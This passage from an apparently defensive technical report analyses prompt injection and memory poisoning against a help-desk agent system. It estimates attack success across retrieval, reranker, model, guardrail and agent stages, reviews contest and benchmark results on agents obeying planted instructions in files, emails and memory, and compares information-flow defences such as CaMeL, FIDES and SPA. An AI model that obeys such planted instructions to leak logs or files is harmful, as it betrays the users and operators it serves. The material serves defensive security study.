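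|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 10% | 11 |
| 0.10 | 10% | 20 |
| 0.15 | 10% | 36 |
| 0.05 | None | 36 |

If attackers also plant *a* new entries each month, and *r* is smaller than *e*, the number levels off at *a*/(*e* − *r*). With two new planted entries a month, 10 per cent expiry and an *r* of 0.05, it levels off at 40, compared with 20 if there were no derived entries.

The experiments above don't give a value for r, because they measured how planted entries affected later tasks, not how many further entries those tasks produced. The help desk could estimate r by adding a few harmless entries with a distinctive phrase and counting the new summaries that repeat it. This count would miss any influence that doesn't preserve the wording.

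### Who may write to the store

The most direct way to lower r is to control what the ticket agent can save. Torres and colleagues had a language model score each proposed memory on criteria such as its source and whether it contained instructions. The strictest version let through an average of 15 per cent of planted entries with three of the models, but 77 per cent with Llama 3.1 8B. A second check at retrieval reduced the attack's overall success rate to below 12 per cent for those three models and to 20 per cent for Llama. The agents' ordinary answers became only slightly worse. But the attackers in these tests didn't know about the defence.

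Trust scores for memory entries can be badly calibrated. Devarangadi Sunil and colleagues tested a filter that gave each proposed entry a trust score. With GPT-4o-mini, the filter rejected all 23 entries, which kept the memory safe but empty. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, it accepted 82 entries, including 54 malicious ones that all received perfect scores.

NVIDIA recommends human approval or stricter cleaning for anything written to a shared store. An employee who spent two minutes checking each of 100 summaries a month would need a little over three hours, and could still miss a plausible false address. Alternatively, the ticket agent could save only entries from fixed lists, as with the restricted messages between agents, but the store would then leave out unusual details that might help with a later fault.

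### Separate stores for each user

MINJA depends on a memory that several users share, so giving each user a separate memory would block it unless the attacker took over the victim's account. Separate memories don't stop the attack by Torres and colleagues, because the outsider's email goes into the victim's own memory.

The help desk's ticket agent could store each customer's summaries separately and search only the manuals and the current customer's summaries. This would keep the false address from March from appearing in June, but it would also exclude a genuine fix that the company had found for the first customer. The company could copy reviewed fixes into a shared store, which would preserve some of the benefit but take staff time.

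### Keeping a record of sources

Software that records each summary's sources can treat a customer's claim differently from a company policy, but the record has to be stored separately from the text that the model writes. When Xu and colleagues asked models to mention sources in the memories themselves, attacks still succeeded. They then had the software store the source separately and block high-risk actions based on outside material unless the user had confirmed them. No unauthorised high-risk action got through while these records were intact. When a fifth of the source information was missing, the software still blocked all unauthorised high-risk actions, but only 81 per cent of legitimate actions went ahead.

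The record also has to include both the text's original source and the last component that handled it. *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?* (2026) tested a memory that gave less weight to sources with low trust ratings. Attacks succeeded every time if the false claim passed through a trusted tool and took on that tool's rating. Giving low-trust sources less weight also reduced accuracy from 100 to 54 per cent, on average, when such a source was correcting a real mistake. A help desk with this rule might ignore a customer who had correctly spotted an error in the manual.

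Simply telling an agent to distrust its memory works poorly. In Kwon's tests, agents with that instruction referred every decision to a person, even when the memory was correct. When they could also consult a reliable staff directory, the three models tested made no wrong decisions. The ticket agent should therefore look up the manufacturer's address in a list that customers can't edit, never in an old summary.

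### Expiry and deletion

Expiry removes old taint only if derived entries don't outlive their sources. If the June summary gets a full new lifetime, the false address can survive long after the March summary has expired. If it instead inherits the earliest expiry date among the entries it drew on, everything derived from the March summary will expire no later than that summary does, whatever the value of r. But good summaries based partly on old tickets would also expire early, and the help desk might lose the fix for a rare fault before the fault recurred.

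Expired entries also have to disappear from the search results. *Revoked but Still Authoritative* (2026) found that Graphiti, one of the memory systems it tested, marks a revoked record with a date but still returns it by default.

If someone discovers the false address in July, the help desk should delete the entry then rather than wait for it to expire. *Always-On Agents* (2026) describes deletion as a cascade, because copies of a fact may remain in logs, summaries, vectors and saved procedures. The software can find the affected summaries only if it has recorded which entries each one came from. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that a false memory can cause an action without supporting it. It is therefore safer to record every entry that was in the agent's context when it wrote a summary than to record only the entries the summary cites.

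That record would lead the help desk to delete too much. If the bad summary was in the agent's context for thirty later tickets, the help desk would delete all thirty of their summaries, even if only six repeated the address. It could instead hide all thirty, have the agent rewrite them without the bad entry, and restore them after a check. Employees couldn't use those summaries in the meantime, and someone would still have to find the customers whose logs had already gone to the wrong address.

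## Measuring how likely an attack is to pass through the whole system

The false-address example assumed that the customer's text got through every step. Before paying for a better guardrail or a stricter memory, a defender needs to estimate how often that would happen.

The attack success rate is the share of attempts that achieve the attacker's goal. Each step has a conditional success rate, which is the share of attempts reaching that step that also pass it. For example, a customer's attachment might contain an instruction for the help desk to email an outside address. Each time an employee asks a question that the attachment might match counts as one attempt. The rates below are invented.

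| Step | Conditional success rate | Attempts still alive afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| The search returns the planted passage | 0.40 | 40% |
| The reranker keeps it | 0.50 | 20% |
| The language model follows it | 0.10 | 2% |
| The guardrail misses the bad answer | 0.30 | 0.6% |
| The ticket agent acts on the answer | 0.50 | 0.3% |

The chain rule of probability gives the success rate for the whole system as the product of the conditional rates:

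0.40 × 0.50 × 0.10 × 0.30 × 0.50 = 0.003

An attack that works 0.3 per cent of the time sounds harmless, but the customer may get many attempts. If each has the same chance p and they are independent, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each attempt has a 0.003 probability of success, the chance that at least one of 200 independent attempts succeeds is about 45 per cent. The customer can make many attempts with a single ticket, because each time an employee asks about the same fault, the system may retrieve its attachment again.

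The chain rule is exact only when each stage's rate is conditional on the attack having passed the earlier stages. Suppose the company measured the guardrail's 30 per cent miss rate on a standard collection of bad answers. The answers that reach it at the help desk come from text that has already passed a search and a reranker, so they probably look more like ordinary answers. If the guardrail misses 60 per cent of those, the success rate doubles to 0.6 per cent per attempt, and the chance of at least one success in 200 attempts rises to about 70 per cent.

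Gandhi and colleagues calculate path scores by multiplying published rates, but nobody measured the rates for later steps on what the earlier steps let through. Such a product can help rank paths for testing, but it is a poor estimate of how often an attack would work.

### Stage-by-stage counts from a contest

In *LLMail-Inject*, Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues (2025) counted how many attack attempts passed each step of a working but artificial system. They ran a public contest in which participants wrote emails to a simulated assistant to try to make it send a particular message to a particular address. Participants knew which defences they faced and learned which steps each email had passed. The main phase ran from December 2024 to February 2025 and drew about 371,000 submissions.

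| Step | Submissions that passed | Conditional success rate |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant retrieves the email | 362,000 of 371,000 | 98% |
| The defences don't detect it | 180,000 of 362,000 | 50% |
| The assistant calls its email tool | 7,200 of 180,000 | 4% |
| The message has the right recipient | 6,100 of 7,200 | 85% |
| The message has the right content | 3,000 of 6,100 | 49% |

About 0.8 per cent of submissions passed every step. The first rate is weak evidence of how often searches in other systems would retrieve a malicious email, because two of the four levels always put the attacker's email in the context.

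The assistant also processed the emails that the defences had detected, so Abdelnabi and colleagues could see what those emails would have done. Emails that were better at controlling the model were also easier to detect. Of the 183,000 detected emails, 34,000 (19 per cent) made the assistant call the tool, compared with 4 per cent of the undetected ones.

The defences detected only half of the retrieved emails, but 88 per cent of those that would otherwise have succeeded. Testing the parts separately would have hidden this difference. About 6.7 per cent of the retrieved emails, detected or not, produced exactly the right message. Multiplying that figure by the retrieval rate and by the half that the defences missed predicts a success rate of 3.3 per cent, four times the real one.

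Some of this pattern may come from pooling results across forty combinations of level, model and defence. One defence, spotlighting, marks outside text so that the model is less likely to obey it, but does not detect attacks. Emails sent against it presumably count as undetected, and few of them made the assistant call the tool. A defender should therefore calculate the rates for each configuration before combining them.

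### Filters that miss the same attacks

If two guardrails each miss 30 per cent of bad answers and their mistakes are independent, together they miss 9 per cent. If they miss exactly the same answers, together they still miss 30 per cent.

Abdelnabi and colleagues later reran their detectors on 25,323 submissions that had made the assistant call the tool. One detector was a text classifier. Another, TaskTracker, compares a language model's internal activity before and after it reads the outside text. The researchers tried TaskTracker with three models from the same family, including Phi-3 and Phi-4. The middle column below shows the product of the two detectors' published miss rates for each pair.

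| Pair of detectors | Missed by both, if independent | Actually missed by both |
|---|---|---|
| Text classifier and TaskTracker on Phi-3 | 9.5% | 11.0% |
| Text classifier and TaskTracker on Phi-4 | 4.7% | 7.6% |
| TaskTracker on Phi-3 and on Phi-4 | 2.8% | 7.3% |

Every pair of detectors missed more attacks than it would have if the two detectors' misses were independent. The gap was largest for the pair that used the same method twice, which missed about two and a half times as many as independence would imply. Cunningham and colleagues found a similar pattern when they compared classifiers and probes. Adding a second detector still helped in every case, but the defender has to test the two together to find out how much.

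Developers sometimes assume that a system's defenses fail independently because of how it is designed. Anthropic protects some of its agents with one layer that inspects incoming data and another that blocks dangerous actions, and says the two fail independently because they act at different points. Acting at different points probably makes shared failures rarer, but Anthropic's published browser tests give results only for the two layers combined, so outsiders can't check whether they fail independently.

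### A malware detector tested as a whole

Testing each component separately can give too high or too low an estimate of how likely an attack is to pass through the whole system, as a Windows malware detector shows. In *Windows Malware Detector as a Compound AI System*, Ponte, Demetrio and colleagues (2026) built a three-level detector modelled on what antivirus companies disclose about their products. The first level looks for signatures, which are byte patterns from known malware. The second is a model that judges a file without running it, and the third is a model that judges a record of what the file does when run in an emulator.

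Ponte and colleagues argue that tests of single components can understate security, because an earlier component may block or weaken an attack before it reaches the one under test. Such tests can also overstate security, because an attacker needs only the few files that get past every component and can concentrate on those.

The signatures correctly decided only about 13 per cent of ordinary test files and left the rest to the models, but they did much better against attacks. In the version of the system without shortcuts, they stopped about 75 per cent of attacks designed against a model by an attacker who did not know the signatures existed. When the attacker knew the signatures, they stopped only about 25 per cent. The 75 per cent figure would be a bad guide for a company whose signatures sit on every customer's computer, where an attacker can read them.

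In one of the fastest versions, the third level stopped almost none of the attacks that got past the first two, although the system caught about 96 per cent of ordinary malware with about 1 per cent false alarms. In these versions, the second level settles the cases it is confident about and forwards only the doubtful ones, so an attacker who made it confident that a file was harmless bypassed the third level. The researchers had also trained the third level on only 3,373 records, the doubtful cases left over from training.

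Anthropic's two-stage classifiers for Claude have a similar structure. A defender with such a cascade should test how often the first stage fails to forward an attack, because the second stage's accuracy doesn't matter for attacks it never receives.

Ponte and colleagues attacked only the first two levels and then ran the resulting files through the whole system. An attacker who could target the whole system directly would do at least as well, so the results are an upper limit on its security. The tests used malware files, so the percentages are not evidence about language models.

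### What repeated attempts add

The 45 per cent figure for the help desk is based on the assumption that the outcome of every step is independent from one attempt to the next. That doesn't hold for a single attachment. If employees keep asking the same question and the store doesn't change, the search will return the same passages each time and the reranker will usually keep the same ones, so chance affects mainly the later steps.

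| What varies between the 200 attempts | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|
| Every step | 45% |
| Only the steps after the reranker | 19% |
| Nothing | 0.3% |

In the middle row, the attachment has a 20 per cent chance of being one that can get through both filters, in which case some attempt will almost certainly succeed eventually. Otherwise every attempt will fail, so more attempts can't raise the overall chance of success above 20 per cent unless the customer uploads a different attachment or employees ask different questions.

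Published tests show the same effect. Anthropic tested Claude Opus 5 with one attempt and with many, and reported the results in the model's July 2026 system card. The table compares these results, and an older one from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, with the results expected if the attempts were independent.

| Model and test | Success per attempt | Attempts | Expected if independent | Measured |
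|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, Gray Swan benchmark | 0.2% | 15 | 3% | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Gray Swan benchmark | 3.1% | 15 | 38% | 20.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, older Gray Swan benchmark | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| Claude Opus 5, coding | 0.56% | 200 | 67% | 33% (13 of 40 scenarios) |
| Claude Opus 5, computer use | 0.54% | 200 | 66% | 7% (1 of 14 scenarios) |

All five results are below the prediction, and the last is far below it. In the computer-use test, about 15 of 2,800 attempts succeeded, an average of 0.54 per cent. All the successes came from one of the fourteen scenarios, where the attack worked about 7.5 per cent of the time.

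When some cases are more vulnerable than others, the chance of at least one success, averaged over the cases, is always lower than the formula gives for the average success rate. The formula therefore gives an upper bound for an attacker who keeps trying without learning from earlier attempts.

An attacker who learns from failures can eventually succeed even when most attempts fail. In the email contest, fewer than 1 per cent of submissions succeeded, but many teams eventually did. On the level where teams also had to steal a figure from another email, with GPT-4o-mini as the assistant, 60 per cent of the teams that tried eventually beat the text classifier. The share was 32 per cent against a language model acting as the detector and 17 per cent against all the defences at once.

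Among successful teams in the main phase, the average number of failures before the first success was 89 against the text classifier, 159 against TaskTracker and 506 against the language model. If every attempt had the same small chance of success, the standard deviation would be about equal to the average, but Abdelnabi and colleagues report a standard deviation of 426 for the text classifier. Some teams were much better than others, or brought a method that had already worked elsewhere, so the average of 89 doesn't describe a typical attacker.

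The help desk's customer would get less feedback than the contestants did, and 200 strange tickets might attract attention. Anthropic makes a similar point about its own tests, in which the attacker could work directly on the test scenarios. Real attackers usually don't know the system's details, and repeated attempts increase their risk of detection.

### Current rates for single models

Gray Swan, a company that tests AI security, built the newer benchmark in the table with the UK AI Security Institute, its US counterpart and several developers. It contains 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks. Anthropic and its partners chose these attacks because they worked on several models. On this benchmark, the chance of at least one success within 15 attempts was 2.6 per cent for Claude Mythos 5, 5.5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.8, 16.5 per cent for Meta's Muse Spark and 43.9 per cent for GPT-5.6 Luna.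 Anthropic tested its own models without extra safeguards and the others through their public services, which may have had extra safeguards.

Newer figures come from a tracker that Gray Swan launched in December 2026 and says it funds itself. According to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, Google's Gemini 4 Argon did best, with attackers succeeding within 15 attacks 2.3 per cent of the time, and the Claude models were close behind. Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, whose weights anyone can download, did worst, at 94.3 per cent. The 15 attacks were all different, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often*.

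Some developers don't publish enough data to fill in a table like the one above. VentureBeat compared safety documents from four developers in 2026 and found that only Anthropic's showed how attack success rose with repeated attempts. OpenAI gave a single score, and Google published no injection results for its Gemini 3 models.

None of these figures can be used in place of the help desk's 0.10, the rate at which its language model follows a planted instruction, because they come from other tasks and even the same model's rate varies greatly between tasks. VentureBeat reported that Claude Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment, while a single attempt succeeded 17.8 per cent of the time when the model operated a graphical interface.

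### The same text in different places

In *Where You Inject Matters* (October 2026), Guo, Liu and colleagues tested whether an agent's response to an instruction depends on where the agent reads it. They gave eight agents long tasks in coding, tool use and office work, and put the same instruction in one of 36 kinds of location, such as a project's README file, a calendar entry or a chat message. A program then checked whether the agent had followed the instruction.

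Guo and colleagues counted success only among runs in which the agent had read the instruction, because an agent can't follow text it never opens. Their figures are therefore conditional success rates for the model's step. The table shows four of the seven harmful goals they tried on GPT-5.4 in the coding tasks.

| Location | List every file in secret | Write code open to SQL injection | Copy a sensitive file | Delete a sensitive file |
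|---|---|---|---|---|
| README file | 86% | 79% | 17% | 0% |
| To-do file | 61% | 59% | 0% | 0% |
| Code file | 19% | 11% | 2% | 0% |
| Data file | 30% | 28% | 5% | 0% |

Guo and colleagues call this the trust region effect, though they measured the model's behaviour, not anything inside it that corresponds to trust. A README usually contains directions for whoever works on the project, so it is plausible that the model has learned to follow them. The attacker's goal mattered as much as the location, since no location made GPT-5.4 delete the file.

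The order in which an agent read its sources made little difference. In 1,440 runs of one office task, the attack succeeded between 3.5 and 6.8 per cent of the time whether the agent read the planted text first, second, third or last, and the uncertainty ranges overlapped. In the earlier experiment on tool calls, success fell steeply with depth, but many agents finished before they reached the instruction. The two results are consistent if depth mainly affects whether an agent reads the text and has little effect on what it does next.

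An agent can rarely open a type of file yet often follow the instructions in it when it does. Gemini 3.1 Pro followed instructions in README and to-do files at a high rate once it had opened them, but it opened them in fewer than 5 per cent of runs, compared with 77 to 88 per cent for code and data files. A defender who ranked files only by how often the agent follows instructions in the ones it opens would put the README first, but multiplying that rate by how often the agent opens each file might change the ranking.

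Most failed attacks left no sign that the agent had noticed them. In the tool-use tests, when GPT-5.4 read a planted instruction and the attack failed, it ignored the instruction 67 per cent of the time and openly refused it 33 per cent. GPT-4o refused in fewer than 1 per cent of the failed attacks on it. A help desk that counted refusals to measure how often customers attacked it would miss most of the attempts.

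Averaged over locations and goals, the eight agents differed widely.

| Agent's model | Coding | Office work | Tool use |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 0.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.0% | 1.6% | 0.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.0% | 2.6% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 12.2% | 3.8% | 0.3% |
| Grok 4.6 | 14.4% | 6.6% | 0.2% |
| GPT-5-mini | 19.0% | 21.5% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67.0% | 65.3% | 19.3% |
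| GPT-4o | Not tested | Not tested | 43.6% |

GPT-5-mini had a perfect score on tool use but obeyed a fifth of the injected instructions in office work, so testing it only on tool use would have missed this weakness. A test of the help desk should therefore put the same harmless instruction in an attachment, a stored ticket summary and a mail server's error message, because the model may respond differently to each.

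### What a score of zero proves

The low scores in that table come from one fixed instruction, and a better attack can raise them substantially. Guo and colleagues also trained a model to write attacks, using GPT-4o as the target, and then tested its attacks on GPT-5.4 in 30 tool-use cases held out from training. Three standard templates failed in all 30, even when placed in the locations the trained attacker had chosen. The trained attacker succeeded in 10 (33.3 per cent). GPT-5.4 read the planted text in every case, so the difference in success came from the wording.

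With only 30 cases, both results are imprecise. The 95 per cent confidence interval (the range of true rates reasonably compatible with the result) is about 19 to 51 per cent for 10 successes and 0 to 11 per cent for none. The ranges don't overlap, so chance is unlikely to explain the difference. But the second range applies only to attacks like those three templates. Running them 3,000 times would narrow that range without revealing anything about the trained attacker.

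Heaton (2026), in *The safety number that was zero until someone tried*, describes an outside firm's test of Anthropic's coding agent in which no attack succeeded in 72 scenarios, each run ten times. A researcher's targeted attempt later worked in roughly 60 to 80 per cent of a small number of trials.

Attacks written by people with time and feedback are also harder to resist than the templates in most benchmarks. Meta's SecAlign, a model trained specifically against prompt injection, had let through fewer than 5 per cent of attacks on existing benchmarks, and GPT-5 had let through at most 0.2 per cent on earlier tests of agents. When Abdelnabi and colleagues replayed emails from their contest, which nobody had adapted to either model, 32 per cent succeeded against SecAlign and 23 per cent against GPT-5.

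### A test procedure for the help desk

The test should run on a copy of the system, with harmless goals such as sending an email to an address the company owns. Each planted text needs an identifier so that the log can show whether the search returned it, whether the reranker kept it, and what the language model, the guardrail and the ticket agent then did. The log should also distinguish text the language model never received from text it ignored, refused to follow, or tried to follow but failed. Measures such as the signal retention rate and the flip rate may help explain why attacks fail at a particular step, but they aren't success rates and shouldn't be included in the product of the steps' success rates.

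On the copy, the guardrail should record its verdict without blocking anything. The email contest used this method to show what the detected messages would have done, and a defender can use it to see whether the answers the guardrail misses are the ones the ticket agent would act on.

Running the whole system is the only way to measure the attack success rate directly, but few attempts reach the later steps. If 1,000 attempts went exactly as in the invented example, the log would look like this.

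| Step | Passed | Rate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search | 400 of 1,000 | 40% | 37–43% |
| Reranker | 200 of 400 | 50% | 45–55% |
| Language model | 20 of 200 | 10% | 7–15% |
| Guardrail | 6 of 20 | 30% | 15–52% |
| Ticket agent | 3 of 6 | 50% | 19–81% |
| Whole system | 3 of 1,000 | 0.3% | 0.1–0.9% |

The intervals use Wilson's formula, which still works when successes are rare. For an observed rate p in n attempts, its limits are

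(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

where z is 1.96 for 95 per cent confidence. The uncertainty grows quickly when attempts repeat. A rate between 0.1 and 0.9 per cent means a chance between about 18 and 83 per cent over 200 independent attempts, so the earlier figure of 45 per cent was much less exact than it looked.

Tests of single parts can narrow the wide intervals if they use the right inputs. The guardrail's rate was measured on only 20 answers. The team could collect several hundred more in which the language model followed a planted instruction, and run only the guardrail on those. Bad answers from a public benchmark would be easier to get, but using them would repeat the mistake of relying on a rate measured on different inputs. If the product of the separate rates then falls outside the interval for the whole system, at least one part was probably tested on inputs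 unlike those it receives in the system.

The formula also assumes that attempts are independent, but repeated runs of the same scenario are not. If Claude Opus 5's computer-use result is treated as 2,800 independent attempts, its interval is 0.3 to 0.9 per cent. But an operator with a new task wants to know whether that task is vulnerable, and the test covered only 14 scenarios, one of which was vulnerable. The interval for the share of vulnerable scenarios is 1 to 31 per cent.

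Near-copies of one attack cause the same problem. The email contest's two phases received 461,640 submissions but only 208,095 different texts. In *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, Zorz (2026) warns that when a red team (the people a company asks to attack its own system) finds more attacks, they may be one attack repeated. Zorz also reports that training on more attacks left agents easier to hijack. The help desk should group its planted texts by method and report how many methods and how many attempts succeeded.

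Fixed texts are useful for comparing one version of the system with the next, but the team also needs testers who can read the log, see where an attack failed and revise it. The testers should report how many attempts they had and what they knew. Following Ponte and colleagues, the company could run one round with testers who know nothing about the guardrail and another with testers who have a copy of it. The difference in results would show how much of the protection depends on keeping the guardrail secret.

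Changing a component makes its old rate unreliable, as well as the rates of all later steps, because those steps now receive different inputs. A new reranker, for example, means retesting the language model, the guardrail and the ticket agent, even though they haven't changed. At the help desk, the search also needs retesting because the ticket agent's summaries return to the document store. The fixed texts can give a first indication, but a rise from three successes in 1,000 to six could easily be chance. A change in the reranker's rate would show up much sooner because hundreds of attempts reach it.

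## Tracking the origin of data and restricting what it can affect

Classifiers and retrieval defences such as RAGPart and RAGMask can fail when an attacker finds better wording, and a vote among passages protects an answer only while few of the passages are planted. With information-flow control, the software records where each piece of data came from and who may see it, and ordinary code uses that record to decide what the data may affect. The code doesn't have to recognise an attack, so better wording doesn't help the attacker get past it.

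### Labels and the rule for combining them

Every item carries a confidentiality label, which records who may read it, and an integrity label, which records how far its sources can be trusted. In the simplest version, the confidentiality label is either public or secret, and the integrity label is either trusted or untrusted. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) traces the method to work by Denning in 1976.

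When the software combines two items, the result takes the stricter label of each kind. A summary of one trusted and one untrusted document is untrusted, and a summary of one public and one secret document is secret. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, also describe finer labels that list people. For a text based on items x and y,

readers = readers of x ∩ readers of y

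writers = writers of x ∪ writers of y

If staff and one customer may read an attachment, and only staff may read an access log, then only staff may read a text based on both. Anyone who was able to write to the attachment or the log could have influenced that text.

Before a tool runs, the software compares the labels with a policy. Costa and colleagues give two basic policies. The first permits a consequential action, such as a payment, only if all the data that influenced it is trusted. The second permits data to leave only if every recipient is allowed to read it. The second policy alone wouldn't stop a prompt injection, since an attacker could still make the agent send an email. But it would limit the email to information its recipients are allowed to read.

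### One email through the checks

Suppose an employee asks the help desk's ticket agent to deal with a printer fault. The customer's attachment describes the fault and, as in the three-agent example, includes a request for the company to send the site's access log to an outside address that supposedly belongs to a repair firm. The table tracks the labels on the agent's context, assuming the attachment fools the agent completely.

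| What the agent reads | Integrity of the whole context | Who may read all of it |
|---|---|---|
| The employee's request | Trusted | Anyone |
| The printer manual | Trusted | Anyone |
| The attachment | Untrusted | Staff and the customer |
| The access log | Untrusted | Staff |

The agent then calls the email tool to send the log to the outside address. This breaks the first policy because the context is untrusted, and the second because the recipient isn't on the staff. The software blocks the call regardless of what the agent has concluded about the repair firm.

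Microsoft's documentation for its Agent Framework describes a similar attack, in which a false bug report tells an agent to publish a file of secrets. The software lets the agent open the file, but the file's label then makes the context private, and the tool for posting public comments can't be used in a private context. In the example, that tool has no integrity rule, so the checks would have let the agent post a misleading comment without secrets if the bug report had asked for one.

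If the ticket agent never opens the log and only tries to send the customer an ordinary reply, the second policy allows the reply because the customer may read everything in the context. The first policy still blocks it because the agent has read the attachment. A help desk that applied both policies this strictly could never answer a customer whose attachment its agent had read.

### A planner that doesn't read the data

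In 2023, Willison proposed a way around this called the Dual LLM pattern, which splits the work between two models. The planning model can call tools but reads only trusted text, such as the employee's request. The quarantined model reads the attachment but has no tools. The software stores the quarantined model's output in a variable, which the planning model can pass to a tool by name without reading its contents.

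For the ordinary reply, the plan might be:

1. Read the attachment and store it as A.
2. Ask the quarantined model to describe the fault in A, and store the description as B.
3. Email B to the customer's registered address.

The attachment can't add a fourth step, because the planner never reads it and the quarantined model can't send anything. The attachment can still change what B says. Costa and colleagues give the example of an email that tells the quarantined model to write an empty summary.

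The pattern also makes tasks impossible when the right next step depends on what the attachment says, because the planner can't read the attachment.

### CaMeL

The two-model pattern protects the control flow (which tools are called and in what order) but not the data flow (the values passed to those tools). Suppose the employee asks the agent to send the log to the repair firm named in the attachment. The planner makes the plan the employee wanted, but the customer chooses the address through the attachment.

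CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, adds a check on the data. As *CaMeLoT* (2026) describes it, the planner writes its plan as a program in a restricted form of Python. An interpreter runs the program and tags every value with its sources and permitted readers. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the values' tags against that tool's policy. CaMeL's term for these tags is "capabilities", which is unrelated to the attacker's capabilities rated earlier.

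*The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) works through a small program in this style. The quarantined model extracts a recipient's address from an email that contains an injection. The injection can't alter the subject or body of the outgoing message, which come from the trusted plan. The address keeps its untrusted tag, so a policy that requires a trusted recipient would block the message.

The protection depends on people writing the right policy for each tool. A mail policy that checked only whether recipients may read the data would still let an attacker send harmless-looking messages under the company's name. Another limit, according to *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025), is that Python features such as dynamic typing and exceptions make it hard to prove anything about a plan before it runs.

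*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) credits CaMeL with eliminating nearly all the prompt injections in the AgentDojo benchmark while keeping task performance comparable. This summary gives no figures, so it can't be ranked against the measurements below.

### FIDES

FIDES, which Costa and colleagues at Microsoft published in May 2025, lets the planner see more. It keeps a label for the planner's whole context. When a tool returns data, FIDES hides only the parts whose labels are stricter than the context's, storing them in variables. For a list of tickets, the planner might see the dates and ticket numbers, with variable names in place of the customers' text.

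If the planner needs information from a hidden text, it can open the variable, which makes its context untrusted. It can also have the quarantined model answer a question in a fixed format, such as yes or no, and read only the answer. FIDES adds the format to the label, so a policy can allow an untrusted "yes" where it would block an untrusted paragraph.

Different arguments of the same tool can have different rules. The help desk could require both the decision to send an email and the recipient to be trusted, but allow the message to be untrusted. It could then send the ordinary reply to the customer but still couldn't send the log to the stranger.

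FIDES's formal guarantee covers data that passes directly from one place to another, but not what an outsider can infer from the agent's choices. If the agent emails a repair firm only when the access log shows a break-in, the firm learns about the break-in from the email's arrival, even if the text contains nothing secret. Costa and colleagues argue that closing this gap would in effect forbid any outgoing message after the agent had read something secret.

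Microsoft now includes FIDES in its Agent Framework as an experimental feature. Operators can set it to log the actions it would refuse instead of blocking them. The help desk could do this for a few weeks to find out how much ordinary work the policies would interrupt.

### SPA

A fixed plan helps less if an agent stores information for later use. In the earlier example, the ticket agent stored a false address in March and the assistant retrieved it in June as the company's own record. *SPA* (Girrens and Wang, August 2026) addresses this problem for agents that keep their results from one request to the next.

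SPA calls its planner once per request, before any tool runs. The planner writes a complete plan in a small language with six kinds of step, including tool calls, branches and loops. A checker then works through the plan, combining labels as it goes, and rejects the plan if any step would break a policy. The planner gets no second attempt, because letting it revise a plan until one passed might help an attacker.

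SPA stores each result as a value, its labels, and a description of what the value represents. Later planners see only the description. When a later plan retrieves the value, the original labels come with it. An address that came from a customer in March would therefore still be untrusted in June, and the checker would reject a plan that used it as a recipient.

The checker also labels decisions. Suppose a plan has the agent email an alert to the fire-safety team if a customer's attachment mentions smoke. The address and the message are trusted, but the customer controls whether the email is sent. SPA gives every step inside a branch the labels of the branch's condition, so this email counts as untrusted. FIDES could allow it if its policy accepted a yes-or-no answer from an untrusted source.

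### Attacks stopped and tasks completed

Costa et al. and Girrens and Wang both used AgentDojo's 97 tasks, which cover office work, travel, banking and Slack. Both also used an attack written with knowledge of the agent's tools. The FIDES paper's task rates below are unweighted averages over the four settings.

| Design and model | Successful attacks without label checks | With label checks | Tasks completed without label checks | With label checks |
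|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, GPT-4o | 152 | 0 | 84.3% | 41.9% |
| All tool results hidden in variables, GPT-4o | 0 | 0 | 46.5% | 45.9% |
| FIDES, GPT-4o | 21 | 0 | 60.6% | 50.0% |
| SPA, GPT-5.4 nano | 4 of 949 | 0 of 949 | 53.0% | 29.0% |

The three GPT-4o rows can be compared with one another. With label checks on, FIDES completed about 8 percentage points more tasks than an ordinary agent. Hiding everything was as safe as any other design, even without checks, and completed only a few fewer tasks. The agent's skill also matters. With o1, which reasons at length before answering, FIDES's lead over the ordinary agent grew to 16 points, partly because o1 handled the variables better.

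The counts of zero successful attacks depend on two choices by the researchers. AgentDojo's automatic scoring counted three successful attacks against FIDES with checks on, and more against the other two designs. Costa and colleagues read these cases and reclassified all of them, some because the software had blocked the action and others because the policy allowed it. One group of attacks had only changed the wording of a text. The researchers also labelled as untrusted every data field that at least one of the benchmark's attacks used. A real defender doesn't know in advance which fields attackers will use, so an attack could come through a field wrongly labelled as trusted.

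In SPA's row, adding labels to a fixed plan removed the last four successful attacks and cut completed tasks by almost half. About 53 per cent of runs stopped at the label check, typically because a plan passed a tool's untrusted output to a tool that required trusted input. The paper also credits labels with reducing attack success by 25 to 35 points in three of the four settings, which can't be right because all four attacks that succeeded without labels were in the fourth, banking. Those figures look more like the drop in completed tasks.

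Comparing the SPA and FIDES rows would be misleading because the models and policies differ. Girrens and Wang also didn't test GPT-5.4 nano as an ordinary agent, so SPA's low attack rate may be partly due to the model itself.

They also split each AgentDojo task into several requests, so that later ones relied on stored results. Labels lowered attack success from 0.3 to 0.2 per cent, but they also lowered task completion from 62.5 to 35.3 per cent. In at least two of the remaining successful attacks, SPA had already rejected the plan. When a later request needed a stored result, the plan retrieved it about 90 per cent of the time, so the planner could usually find values that were hidden from it. The test provides little evidence about false addresses that stay in storage until a later request uses them, because the attack mostly targets fresh tool results. Even when later planners could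 read the stored values, only 0.6 per cent of attacks succeeded.

### SafeFlow

*SafeFlow* (Dai, Ying and colleagues, July 2026) applies labels to systems of several agents to address harmful jobs whose parts look harmless. For example, one agent reads a password file, another rewrites its contents and a third sends an email, so no single agent handles the whole theft.

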